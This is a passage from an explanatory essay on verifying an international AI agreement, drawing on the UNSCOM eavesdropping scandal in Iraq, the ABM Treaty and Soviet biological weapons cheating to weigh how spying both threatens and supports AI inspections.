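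In early 1999, American newspapers reported that this was partly true. Inspectors had carried equipment to intercept the Iraqi security services' radio traffic, because UNSCOM believed those services were hiding weapons. The same services protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were also useful to anyone planning to overthrow or bomb his government. In March the Washington Post reported a separate operation that UNSCOM did not know about. American personnel had hidden equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras at Iraqi sites, so that they could listen to Iraqi military communications.

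American officials said intelligence support had helped the inspectors do their job. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that the commission had spied for any country. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, accused the United States of taking over the eavesdropping for its own purposes.

UNSCOM had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the reports did not end the inspections. But they made it harder to send the same organisation back. The UN replaced UNSCOM a year later with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Iraq did not admit them until November 2002, so inspections stopped for almost four years.

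AI inspections would create a similar problem with equipment. A monitoring device beside an AI chip is much better placed to collect secrets than a camera relay in the desert. The host country will want to open the device and check it for hidden functions, while the inspecting country will worry that the host could alter it. Unlike the UN and Iraq, the two countries would be inspecting each other, so either could retaliate for spying by expelling the other's inspectors. That threat might discourage spying, but carrying it out could end the agreement.

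### Spying as a check on cheating

Espionage can also help an agreement last. If a country has sources inside its rival's AI programme, it may learn about a secret project that inspectors have missed, and a rival that expects this has less reason to start one. The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip factories put the chance that espionage would expose a secret project at over 70%, but this was a personal guess about a world without new AI chips. If that chance were spread evenly over a five-year pause, espionage would provide almost two thirds of the detection that Gan's example needs at the start.

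The Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project while allied with the United States. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), notes that the project was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviets. It predicts that the Chinese government would find out about a secret American AI effort in the same way. Kokotajlo, in the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, uses the wartime alliance as a model for Plan A, because the two countries planned a war together without trusting each other.

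Some arms control treaties have openly relied on intelligence. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check compliance with their own satellites and other technical means, and not to interfere with each other's. Satellites could count missile launchers. They can also spot a new data centre, but they can't show what software is running inside, so an AI agreement would probably need more help from human sources.

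Human sources can be slow to expose cheating. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built a huge secret programme to make them. Western governments suspected this, but they got a detailed account from inside only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. A secret AI project that stayed hidden for that long would have more than enough time to finish.

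A government cannot easily tell a spy who is looking for violations from one who is stealing weights. The same source inside a data centre could do both. Security strong enough to protect a country's models would also make it harder for a rival's spies to confirm that the country was keeping the agreement. The rival would then have to rely more on formal inspections, which also create opportunities for spying.
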